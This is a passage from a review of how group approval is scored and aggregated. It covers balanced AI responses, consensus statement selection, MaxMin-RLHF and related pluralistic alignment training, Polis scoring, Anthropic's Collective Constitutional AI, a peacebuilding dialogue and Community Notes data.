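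Losses of this size can make the choice of score matter. If the 26% is a proportional loss from the average score of .74, the conservative side falls to .55. The result then depends on how much more liberals approve of the balanced response than of the conservative one, which starts at .48:

- The balanced response has a higher group-weighted mean if liberals gain more than 19 points.
- It has a higher geometric mean if they gain more than about 17 points.
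- It has a higher minimum if they gain anything at all.

With the average gain of 21 points, the balanced response scores only slightly higher on the two means. With a gain of 18, the conservative response would have the higher group-weighted mean, though the balanced one would still have the higher geometric mean and minimum. Even with a gain of 21 points, the conservative response would have the higher person-weighted mean if conservatives made up more than about 52% of raters. A 14% loss, like the one on police funding, is only about ten points, so an average gain on the other side would easily outweigh it.

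This calculation compares only two responses and takes its starting figures from the averages, so it doesn't show which response won on abortion. On every issue, including abortion, at least one of the eight responses scored above .60 with both sides.

How much ratings drop from a one-sided response to a balanced one also depends on the survey question. When participants rated whether a response was fair, the average drop was at most 2%. People evidently find it easier to call a response fair than to approve of it. An organisation that asks about fairness will therefore see less conflict between groups, and the choice of score will matter less.

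Few people strongly disliked the balanced responses. On average across the seven statements, 4% of their readers gave a score of 0.25 or less, compared with 7% for the default responses and 14% for the one-sided responses. Readers who disliked a balanced response complained about clarity twice as often as those who disliked a default response, and also complained more often about false balance.

Approval doesn't measure accuracy, so Stray and colleagues chose issues that depend mainly on values. They expect readers to penalise misleading arguments from the other side, which would push responses towards accuracy, but they leave this for future studies to test. They also discuss the objection that treating two sides equally can entrench an existing imbalance of power. They reply that a smaller side already gets more weight per person, and that people often disagree about which side is more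 powerful. To decide who counts as a side, they suggest representing a position when enough people hold it, an idea they take from justified representation.

### Choosing statements for small groups

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues tried to find statements that four or five particular people could agree on, whereas the AI responses in PARETO had to suit two sides of a national debate. The 3,211 participants, all in the United Kingdom, discussed questions such as whether to lower speed limits in 746 groups. Each member wrote a short opinion. A 70-billion-parameter language model used these opinions to write candidate statements, and a second one, the reward model, predicted how much members would agree with them. The members then rated the selected statements from 1 to 7.

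The main version selected the statement with the highest predicted mean agreement. In 40.8% of the rounds where the group had begun divided, one of its statements won at least mild agreement from every member. Without the selection step, the same language model produced such a statement in 31.9% of those rounds. Participants preferred their favourite AI-written statement to their favourite opinion from another member 65% of the time. The statements also reflected the particular group. When the researchers left a member's opinion out of the input, that member's agreement was about half a point lower than that of members whose opinions were included.

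Changing the selection rule brought no reliable benefit. Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the mean, the product or the minimum of their predicted scores. If selection worked as intended, the statements chosen by each rule would do best when judged by that same rule, but none did. The only statistically clear difference was the opposite of what was expected, with statements chosen by the mean having higher minimum agreement than those chosen by the minimum.

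The researchers suggest that choosing by the mean already helps the least satisfied member, so the rules tend to make similar choices. That would explain a tie between the rules but not a reversal. Prediction error may explain more. If a group's five members would agree equally with a statement and the model's errors for each of them are independent, the lowest of the five predictions has about one and a half times the standard error of their mean. Picking the highest minimum out of 16 candidates is therefore affected more by lucky errors than picking the highest mean.

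The reward model's estimates of agreement may also not be comparable between people. The model was trained on pairs of statements rated by the same person, which give only the difference between two scores. Adding ten to every score for one member would leave these comparisons unchanged. It would also raise every candidate's mean equally, so the ranking by the mean would stay the same. But the ranking by the minimum could change, because that member would no longer have the lowest score. Bakker and colleagues assumed that the scores were comparable, which matters far more for the minimum and the product than for the mean.

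### Training a model on the least satisfied group

Selection can only choose from what a model has already written, but developers can also use the score in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. With a single reward model, groups that supply more comparisons have more influence on the result.

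In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed training on the minimum of the groups' average rewards. Their method first sorts raters into groups by alternately assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and refitting each reward model to its assigned raters. It then trains the language model in rounds, each time finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the model to raise that group's reward.

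The method compares the groups' averages over all prompts rather than scoring each response by its minimum, so a model could please group A on half the prompts and group B on the other half and still have a high minimum. As in the consensus study, each group's reward model is trained only on differences between responses, so developers need some other way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

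The main experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, and had no human raters. GPT-4 simulated two groups with conflicting tastes and judged how often each group would prefer the trained model's answers to the original model's. The table shows averages over three such pairs.

| Training method | Win rate with group A | Win rate with group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
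| One reward model, A twice as large | 56.3% | 48.2% | 52.3% |
| One reward model, A ten times as large | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Minimum across two reward models | **56.6%** | **57.2%** | **56.9%** |

With a single reward model, group B's score fell as its share shrank. In a separate test where group A was ten times as large as group B, that reward model predicted B's choices correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Training on the minimum gave both groups their best scores, and the average rose along with the worse-off group's score.

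This is weaker evidence for the minimum than it looks. Chakraborty and colleagues learned the two reward models from groups of equal size, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where the advantage is 1.4 points for A and 4.3 for B. With only 50 test questions per pair of groups, differences that small could be due to chance. The experiment also introduced separate reward models and the minimum together, so the benefit may come from the separate models, which avoid blending incompatible tastes. Averaging their rewards might have worked just as well.

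Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested the same method on groups of unequal size. In a film-review task, an artificial majority wanted concise text and a minority mostly wanted positive text. Training on the minimum gave the minority an average score of .673 when it supplied 20% of the data, and .590 when it supplied 1%. A model trained with perfect knowledge of both groups' tastes would have given the minority .808. Using the minimum can direct training towards a small group, but it relies on an estimate of what the group wants, which is poor when there is little data.

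Their remedy is similar to partial pooling. The reward model learns features of good responses from everyone's data and then learns how much each group values them. This raised the minority's score to .687 at a 1% share and .725 at 20%. In a second task, on mathematical explanations, sharing features helped the minority at shares of up to 10%, raising its score from .137 to .288 at 5%, but at 15% and 20% the minority scored slightly lower than with separate reward models. Pooling is most useful when a group has little data of its own. The scores from separate reward models were also erratic in this task, with .239 at a 1% share and .137 at 5%, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

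Neither study compared training on the minimum of the groups' separate rewards with training on their average. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) made this comparison, using countries as groups, and also tried a rule that adapts during training. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the work to three small models and to US demographic groups.

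Their models had to predict how a typical group would answer survey questions, either as percentages or as a ranking of the possible answers. The prompt named no particular group, so one answer had to suit them all. Each group's reward was the match between that answer and another model's estimate of the group's views. Under the minimum, only the worst-matched group counted on each question. The adaptive rule gives every group some weight, but more to groups that have done badly so far:

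$$\alpha_g \propto e^{-h_g/0.1}$$

Here $h_g$ is a running average of the group's past rewards, and a group whose average is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. With many groups, the combined reward is close to a weighted average in which the weights change as groups catch up.

In most tests, the adaptive rule gave a higher average than training on the minimum, and often a higher score for the worst-off group. When Gemma-2-2B predicted percentages and the groups were countries, the adaptive rule produced an average of .861 and a worst-group score of .843, both higher than training on the minimum produced. The adaptive rule raised worst-group scores by up to 28% compared with training on the average.

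One possible reason is that training on the minimum discards the other groups' rewards at each step, so the model learns from less information and can keep switching which group it optimises for. A score that works well for testing a finished model can therefore work poorly for training one.

There were exceptions. When the model Llama-3.2-3B ranked answers and the groups were demographic groups in the US, the two rules traded average approval against the worst-off group:

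| Training rule | Average score | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | .434 | **.294** |
| Adaptive weights | **.499** | .285 |

Here, training on the minimum raised the worst-off group's score by 0.9 points and lowered the average by 6.5. But with the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, training on the minimum gave the higher average in the percentage task with US groups, at .823 compared with .780. All these scores measure how well a model imitates survey answers. They don't show whether people in any of the groups would approve of a longer piece of text.

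*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses human votes to combine existing models instead of training a new one. Its data include votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability of being used, chosen so that no single model would beat the mixture in pairwise votes. The robust version also guards against some groups counting for more than their share of the votes suggests. Increasing this protection raised the worst-off group's win rate on votes held back for testing and modestly lowered the win rate in the best-served groups. It also reduced the difference between training and test win rates from about 6% to 2%.

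The mixture helps because groups prefer different models. For example, voters who didn't write in English liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than its overall position suggests, even compared with the generally stronger Opus 4 Thinking. A mixture can include both models instead of compromising on one.

Methods that learn from comparisons still face a limit, even if they can give different answers in different contexts. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) proves that when each person makes only one comparison, no algorithm can guarantee a given group more than a certain fraction of the highest average welfare the group could have had. Asking more people doesn't raise that guarantee, because a single choice from each person doesn't show how strongly they feel.

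## Polls and dialogues that rank statements by group approval

Polis shows participants one short statement at a time rather than asking them to compare responses. They agree, disagree or pass, and can also submit statements for others to vote on. Each group therefore has an approval rate for every statement its members have voted on.

Governments in Taiwan, Finland and the United Kingdom have used Polis, as have political movements and charities. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the votes from 119 Polis conversations. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, and the largest had more than 33,000 participants.

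### From votes to a score

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how the software finds the groups. The software records an agreement as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each gap with the statement's average vote. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many columns of numbers in a few, to place the remaining participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre, so the software moves them back outwards. For example, it doubles the distance from the centre for someone who has voted on a quarter of the statements.

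K-means clustering then divides the map into two to five groups. The best number of groups can fluctuate as votes arrive, so the software adopts a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row.

For each statement, the software then estimates every group's approval rate and multiplies the estimates:

$$\hat a_g = \frac{\text{agrees}_g + 1}{\text{votes}_g + 2}, \qquad \text{group-informed consensus} = \prod_{g=1}^{k} \hat a_g$$

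The total number of votes includes passes, so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The added 1 and 2 come from the two pseudo-votes described in the section on small samples, one for the statement and one against it.

Suppose 60 people in group A vote on a statement and 54 agree. Their estimated approval is 55/62, or .887. Group B has only three members, and the table shows how the score depends on their votes.

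| Votes in group B | Estimated approval in B | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Three agree | .80 | .710 |
| Two agree, one disagrees | .60 | .532 |
| One agrees, two disagree | .40 | .355 |
| Three disagree | .20 | .177 |
| One agrees, two haven't voted | .67 | .591 |
| Nobody has voted | .50 | .444 |

If nobody in B has voted, the formula gives the same estimate as it would for an even split. The statement therefore ranks below one that two of the three like and above one that two of the three dislike. Without the imaginary votes, the software would divide zero by zero.

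The imaginary votes weaken a small group's support as well as its veto. If B had 30 members and they all agreed, its estimate would be .97 and the score .859. A statement with strong support in a small group can therefore rank below one with weaker support in a large group.

Groups with few votes on a statement are probably common. The median conversation in Gelauff's data had about 79 votes per statement, so a group with a tenth of the voters would cast about eight. Polis also shows some statements much more often than others. After ten votes, it is designed to give a statement that everyone has agreed with 121 times the priority of one that everyone has disagreed with, other things being equal. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. If the first few voters dislike a statement or pass on it, it may get few further votes, which leaves the imaginary votes with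 much of their influence.

A statement's author can have a doubtful real vote too, because Polis automatically records whoever submits a statement as agreeing with it. Gelauff used authors' other votes to predict how they would have voted on their own statements, and predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the statements for which a prediction was possible. Some authors may have submitted statements to see how others would react, or the predictions may be wrong. In a group of three, the author's automatic vote is a third of the total.

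The Computational Democracy Project expects the product to rank statements with 70% to 80% approval in every group above statements that a couple of large groups push through. This depends on how many people in the remaining group agree. With three groups and no smoothing, 75% approval in each gives a product of .42, so a statement with unanimous approval in two groups ranks higher if more than 42% of the third group agree.

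### When the clustering changes

Votes on other statements can change a ranking by shifting the clusters. Suppose 100 participants, 60 in group A and 40 in group B, have all voted on statements J and K. In A, 54 people agreed with J and 40 with K. In B, 16 agreed with J and 28 with K. After more voting on other statements, the software moves 20 people from A to B. All 20 had agreed with J, and 14 of them had agreed with K.

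| Clustering | Score of J | Score of K |
|---|---|---|
| A has 60 people, B has 40 | .359 | **.457** |
| A has 40 people, B has 60 | **.497** | .446 |

J now ranks above K, although nobody has changed their vote on either. The new members of B have raised that group's approval of J from 40% to 60%.

The number of groups can also change, and each additional group tends to lower the product, as in the earlier example of splitting a group in two. When new votes arrive, Polis starts from the previous map and clusters, so the final groups depend partly on the order of the votes. To test how much this procedure affects the number of groups, Gelauff took the final votes from 112 conversations and clustered them from scratch, using the same range of possible group numbers. The number of groups changed in 42 conversations, rising in 33 and falling in nine. Twelve conversations now had five groups,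 whereas Polis had reported five groups in three conversations.

The test shows that a statement's score can depend on the history of a conversation as well as on the final votes, though Gelauff doesn't claim that the new groupings are better. The published data don't include the intermediate maps and clusters, so researchers can't use the data to reconstruct the reported groups.

The software also has to divide participants into at least two groups, even if they agree about nearly everything. This does little harm to the ranking if the two groups vote alike, but a reader may mistake the groups for real camps. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own clustering once voting has closed. They could also calculate the scores under several plausible clusterings and give more weight to statements that rank high in all of them.

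### Choosing principles for an AI model

In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, used group-informed consensus to select principles for training a model, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI model judges which of two responses fits a principle better, and these judgements help to train the final model. Anthropic's employees had compiled the existing constitution, and the exercise tested whether the public could supply one instead.

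In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently read about and discussed generative AI, because people in unscreened pilots had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. The researchers changed Polis so that people had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own.

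The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicates, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to implement, leaving 275. Moderators had discarded about three quarters of the statements before any were selected by score. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the exercise, acknowledges that some of these decisions were subjective and that reasonable people could disagree with them.

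Polis's method divided the participants into two groups. The statements' scores ranged from .04 to .96, with a median of .70. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and worked down the public ranking until they had the same number. They wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they didn't know how a very different length would affect training.

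This put the cutoff at a score of .723, which a statement could reach with about 85% approval in each group, or with unanimous approval in one and 72% in the other. With three groups, the same score would have required about 90% in each. But the researchers had fixed the number of ideas rather than the score, so the cutoff would have changed too.

A statement with 92% approval overall could still miss the cutoff. If one group had four fifths of the participants and 98% of them agreed, but only 70% of the other group did, the product of the two approval rates would be .686.

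Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements that failed for lack of consensus between the groups. One said that AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights, and the other that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both were among the 21 statements the researchers wrote to start the conversation. They don't report the groups' approval rates for either, so the examples don't show that a plain average would have kept them. Other statements, including one that AI should be an ordained minister and another that it shouldn't give advice, failed because too few people agreed overall.

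The choice of score probably affected only a minority of the principles. On the median statement, the shares of people who agreed and disagreed differed by 75 percentage points. When a large majority agrees, the two groups of raters can differ widely in approval only if one of them is small.

The researchers also reworded the winning statements as instructions for choosing between responses and merged similar ones, partly to avoid giving extra weight to ideas that many people had submitted. For example, three statements about racism, sexism and discrimination became a single principle. The final constitution had 75 principles. Participants had voted only on the original statements, and people who approved of each one might not approve of the merged version.

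Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, but the public one emphasised impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who used them noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

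These results compare the public's principles with the company's. The researchers didn't train a third model on statements chosen by average or minimum approval, so the results can't show whether multiplying the groups' approval rates was a good way to choose statements. They also left open how a model should act when two popular principles conflict. Participants voted on each principle separately, so their votes don't show which should take priority.

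Anthropic has since moved away from short lists of principles. Its *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduces a detailed document that explains the company's intentions and the reasons for them. Statements that people vote on one at a time are much harder to assemble into a long, connected argument than into a short list. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped with the text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* also credits several Claude models.

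In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) points out that the new document doesn't mention the 2023 exercise. He argues that Anthropic showed that public participation was feasible and then ignored the evidence. The exercise showed that a company can train a working model on publicly chosen principles, but it involved only one sample of Americans and a much simpler kind of constitution.

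*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests involving the public differently, through a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would choose three constitutions from a pool of candidates. AI companies would have to adopt one of the three to win US federal contracts. Because the council would choose between complete documents, nobody would need to combine popular statements into one, but members would have less control over individual principles.

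### A dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used both the minimum and the intercept in their dialogue, which ran from April to July 2024. They organised it with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues. About 120 people then took part in a joint phase. The organisers haven't published the size of each group.

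The organisers made Palestinian citizens of Israel a separate group because a division into two sides could have marginalised people who may not fully identify with either. This decision also affects any average that weights groups equally. Israeli Jews have a third of the weight in such an average, but would have had half if the organisers had combined the two Palestinian groups.

Participants answered questions in their own words on Remesh and voted on a sample of one another's answers. Software predicted the votes they hadn't cast. The organisers then used two separate tests to look for statements with support on all sides.

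The first test used the minimum, so a statement passed if its lowest approval rate across a set of demographic groups was above a threshold. The organisers could include groups based on age, gender or religiosity as well as the three sides of the conflict. They saw a risk in using many groups, because the software might wrongly predict low approval in just one of them and exclude a good statement.

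The risk of wrongly rejecting a statement grows quickly with the number of groups. Suppose 75% of each group would approve of a statement, the threshold is 60%, and the predictions typically miss by eight percentage points. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one group's prediction falls below the threshold is about 9% with three groups and 31% with 12. The minimum is biased downwards in small samples for the same reason.

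The second test used the matrix-factorization model from Community Notes, with votes coded as 1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement. It doesn't use demographic labels, so a bad prediction for one small subgroup can't exclude a statement by itself. The organisers calculated each statement's distance from an ideal point with a factor of zero and an intercept of 2:

$$d = \sqrt{f_s^2 + (i_s - 2)^2}$$

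A statement passed if $d$ was small enough. The ideal intercept of 2 equals the full difference between a vote for and a vote against, so in practice a higher intercept brings a statement closer to the ideal. Leaning towards one side increases the distance. For example, a statement with an intercept of 0.70 and a factor of 0.60 is as far from the ideal as a neutral one with an intercept of about 0.57. With a factor of 0.30, the equivalent is 0.67. Small leanings therefore add very little to $d$. Unlike X, the method sets no fixed limit on the factor.

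The organisers kept every statement that passed either test. This approach retains good statements that one test misses, but it also lets through more bad ones. The extra bad statements were acceptable because the selected statements were only input to a later vote. If the organisers had published the statements immediately, requiring both tests would have been safer.

An AI model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series extracted the main ideas from the selected statements and rewrote them as a shorter list. Language experts checked the results, and representatives of all sides reviewed them. Participants then voted on every rewritten statement, so they could reject the edited wording, which they could not do in the 2023 exercise. The organisers counted only votes actually cast.

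### Equal power in the final vote

Participants rated their agreement with each statement and also ranked the statements. From these votes the organisers calculated three measures that don't depend on the size of each side:

- The minimum was the lowest share of any side who agreed or strongly agreed.
- The Dowdall score gave a statement one point for a first place, half a point for a second, a third of a point for a third, and so on. The organisers averaged these points within each side, then across the three sides.
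- The instant-runoff ranking repeatedly eliminated the statement with the fewest first places. The organisers calculated each side's share of first places separately and averaged the three shares.

The second and third measures apply the group-weighted mean to rankings. Suppose everyone on one side ranks a statement first and everyone on the other two sides ranks it fourth. Its Dowdall score is .50, the same as a statement that everyone ranks second. If every person counted equally and the first side had 60% of the voters, the statement would score .70.

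The joint phase produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to people in the region. Every demand had at least 90% agreement on each side, and every message had at least 84%. The measures rank different messages highest.

| Message to residents | Minimum | Dowdall score | Runoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% | **.50** | **1** |
| Demand an end to occupation and settlement expansion | 84% | .47 | 2 |
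| Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% | .49 | 3 |
| Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | **96%** | .43 | 4 |
| Create a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% | .20 | 5 |

The message about self-determination had the highest minimum but came fourth in the runoff, while the message about occupation had the lowest minimum and came second. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of all hostages had the second-lowest minimum of the five demands, at 92%, but it came first in the runoff, and its Dowdall score was .88, compared with .33 for the next highest. An approval rate shows how many people accept a statement, but not how much it matters to them.

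Small differences between the minimums mean little. If the three groups were equally large, each would have had about 40 members, and the 12-point gap between the highest and lowest minimum in the table would represent about five people.

Approval of at least 84% in every group is still high by other measures, since the group-weighted mean and geometric mean must also be at least .84. But the product of the three approval rates could be as low as .59, well below the cutoff of .723 in the 2023 exercise. That exercise, with its two groups, could have accepted a statement that more than a quarter of one group didn't support.

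Konya and colleagues describe the project as a case study. The participants were peacebuilders who chose to take part, so their agreement doesn't show what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept. The 84% figure applies only to the joint statements intended for an outside audience, which were the only ones the organisers published. The project had no control condition, such as a similar dialogue that used average approval or relied on human facilitators alone. The final vote shows that the participants supported the statements, but not that the minimum or the intercept was needed to find them.

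The final vote also couldn't reveal every objection that the union might have let through, because the published minimum covers only the three sides of the conflict. A statement could, for example, have had high approval on each side even if most religious participants on every side disliked it.

Konya and colleagues note that people agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones, so ranking by approval across groups, however it is summarised, may favour statements too vague to commit anyone to anything. They suggest combining approval with a measure of concreteness, which could help to find common ground specific enough for a peace agreement.

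## What the records of Community Notes show

X publishes the proposed notes, their ratings and their statuses, so researchers can check what the intercept rewards in practice. Selvam and colleagues used data from January 2025, when 59.7% of the 126.9 million ratings were "Helpful". Of the 1.85 million notes, only 7.9% had "Helpful" status, 4.0% were "Not Helpful", and 88.1% were labelled "Needs More Ratings".

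Many rules would produce a large gap between these figures. When both sides supply equal numbers of ratings and have average leniency, the intercept threshold requires 80% of raters to find a note helpful, so a note with 60% approval falls well short. It would also have failed the earlier supermajority rule, which required 84%.

The publication rate depends on which notes researchers count. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings from up to March 2025. In 27% of the notes, the writer argued that the post didn't need a note, and X never displays such notes. Of the rest, 12.0% had "Helpful" status.

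A snapshot also misses notes that were public only briefly. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 437,396 notes from late 2022 to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them at some point, but only 7.0% kept their status.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) also puts the publication rate at about 10%, and finds that it was declining. It estimates the effect of publication on contributors with a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Contributors who had a note published went on to write more notes, so a low publication rate may reduce the future supply of notes.

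### Too few ratings or too little agreement

Many unpublished notes lack raters, as the label "Needs More Ratings" suggests. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, the median note had 26 ratings, and 16.9% of notes had fewer than the five that X requires before scoring a note. By the calculation in the section on small samples, even a note that everyone likes may need about 22 ratings.

*Two Fault Lines* has more recent data, covering 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings each as of June 2026. X had published 10.85% of these notes overall and 18.3% of those with at least 50 ratings. These figures imply that X had published between 5% and 6% of the notes with fewer than 50 ratings, and that nearly four in ten of the unpublished notes had at least 50. A shortage of raters therefore does not fully explain why notes go unpublished.

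The comparison between rates is imperfect because publishing a note attracts ratings. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped by 39% when X displayed a note. Some notes therefore have many ratings because X published them, so giving every note 50 ratings would probably not raise the overall rate to 18.3%.

Disagreement accounts for much of the rest. The next table shows some of the topics in *Two Fault Lines*. Political division is the average distance of a topic's notes from zero on the main axis.

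| Topic | Political division | Share of notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | .27 | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | .28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | .31 | 12.6% |
| COVID and vaccines | .44 | 9.0% |
| Elections | .50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | .53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | .40 | 6.3% |

The researchers assigned topics using mostly English keywords, which matched only about a fifth of the notes. The differences between topics are still large, with notes about scams reaching readers about four times as often as notes about immigration.

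X published 71.5% of the notes that had at least 100 ratings and divided raters very little, both politically and on the second axis discussed below. An ordinary uncontroversial note can therefore reach the threshold if enough people rate it.

### From a supermajority to the intercept

The old 84% rule and the intercept threshold treat minorities differently. Suppose everyone on one side likes a note. If each side supplies half the ratings, the old rule required 68% approval from the other side, while the intercept threshold requires 60% if raters are of average leniency. If the other side supplies only 10% of the ratings, the old rule would publish the note even if that whole side objected, since 90% of raters would still approve. The note's intercept would be only .19, below the threshold, assuming factors of ±0.5 and an average number of ratings.

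Wojcik and colleagues compared the rules in a December 2021 survey of Twitter users who were not Birdwatch contributors. They randomly assigned people to see a potentially misleading tweet alone or with a note. Those who saw a note that passed the 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, the same reduction as for all the notes tested. For notes selected by matrix factorization, the reduction was 41%.

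Another group of respondents said how helpful they found the notes. The table gives the share who answered "somewhat" or "extremely" helpful.

| Party | Notes that passed the 84% rule | Notes selected by matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 71% | **75%** |
| Independents | 41% | **51%** |
| Republicans | 35% | **47%** |

Matrix factorization did better with all three groups, so the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum are all higher for its selection. The largest gain was among Republicans, the least satisfied group, although the margin of error on their 47% was about 12 points.

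The survey is weaker evidence for bridging than these numbers suggest. It tested only 38 notes, and the number of responses implies that about 34 of them passed the 84% rule, while matrix factorization selected about nine. Any stricter rule might have picked better notes. The company also used this survey to choose among several algorithms, and the top score in such a comparison tends to overstate how good the algorithm is.

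A new survey in April 2022 avoided that problem by testing 46 fresh notes that the chosen algorithm had scored highly, but it didn't compare the algorithm with the 84% rule. The notes reduced agreement with the tweets by 26%. Some had intercepts as low as 0.30, which may partly explain the smaller effect. Among respondents, 78% of Democrats, 53% of independents and 48% of Republicans found the notes helpful, so a high intercept didn't guarantee majority approval among Republicans. Contributors on the right-leaning side of the model's axis may have different standards from Republicans in general.

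*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* compares the eight months before the switch to bridging on 28 February 2022 with the seven months after it. The researchers applied both the old rule and bridging to the same English-language notes. Bridging gave fewer notes a verdict of "Helpful" or "Not Helpful", though the share with a verdict grew over time. The researchers describe bridging as trading coverage for broader agreement.

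They also had outside evaluators judge 80 notes from each period, with ten people judging each note. On average, 58% of evaluators found a note from the earlier period helpful, compared with 64% for the later one. Chance could explain the difference. Because they drew the notes at random, regardless of status, the test compares what contributors wrote in the two periods and can't show which rule picked better notes.

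The clearest changes were in how contributors rated one another. The study mapped contributors as a network, in which a link was positive if one contributor mostly liked another's notes and negative if they mostly disliked them. A score measured how neatly the network split into two opposing camps, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect split. After the switch, contributors were less partisan but harsher, as this score fell from .74 to .65 and the share of negative links rose from 32% to 39%. Both changes were larger among people who had been active in both periods, so newcomers alone can't explain them.

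X had told contributors about the new rule in a banner, so the rule may have changed their behaviour. Other things also changed in 2022, and the study had no control group. If the rule did affect how people rate, applying the old rule to today's ratings wouldn't show what X would have published had it kept that rule.

### Elections in four countries

The designers tested the intercept in the United States, where one political axis describes much of the public debate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked whether the model's axis is also political elsewhere. They estimated each X account's political position from the members of parliament it followed, then compared that position with the factors of notes under the account's posts.

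The factors of notes matched the political positions of the people who wrote the posts well in all 13 countries. Given one post whose note had a positive factor and another whose note had a negative one, one could tell from the posters' political positions which was which 81% of the time on average, ranging from 73% in Israel to 85% in Poland. In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress had negative factors, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members had positive ones. In some countries, notably Japan and Brazil, the factor also reflected attitudes towards elites and institutions.

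The researchers then looked at notes written around four national elections, from a month before the vote to a week after it.

| Election | Election notes with "Helpful" status | All notes from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation reached "Helpful" status. This is higher than the 27.2% in *Two Fault Lines*, which used different keywords and a later dataset.

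The rate also varied by author. Only 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts, and fewer than 0.1% of those from Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, received a "Helpful" note. Parody and entertainment accounts had much higher rates. These figures leave out deleted posts, and authors often delete a post once a note appears. By the time the researchers collected the posts, 33% of those with a "Helpful" note were no longer available, compared with 15% of the others. The election figures are more reliable because the researchers could count notes even for posts that no longer existed.

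Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the system undermoderates polarizing content by design. They didn't judge the accuracy of the unpublished notes, so some of the shortfall could be due to weaker notes about elections. The model may also approve notes too readily when they concern disputes that don't follow political lines, such as those between football fans.

DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a viral claim from June 2026 that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes in a batch of ballots. The claim was false and the facts were easy to check, but none of the roughly 50 notes that tried to correct it appeared. DiResta attributes this to raters who couldn't agree on verifiable facts. Some notes may also have received few ratings because there were so many on the same rumour.

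### Notes that lose their status

X keeps recalculating a note's score after displaying it. Of the 43,782 displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed, 30.2% later lost their "Helpful" status. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about politics or health, or on posts by verified accounts or accounts with many followers.

The researchers compared each rater's past ratings with those of the note's author to find out who was responsible. They called a rater dissimilar if the rater and the author had disagreed more than a typical pair who gave opposite ratings to the same note. Dissimilar raters supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after the note was displayed, while similar raters supplied 26.5% and everyone else supplied the rest.

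Displaying a note had opposite effects on these groups. Among notes that later disappeared, the number of favourable ratings minus unfavourable ones per quarter of an hour immediately rose by 0.59 among similar and other raters, but fell by 0.08 among dissimilar raters. Over four hours, changes of that size would add about nine net favourable ratings from similar and other raters and about one net unfavourable rating from dissimilar raters.

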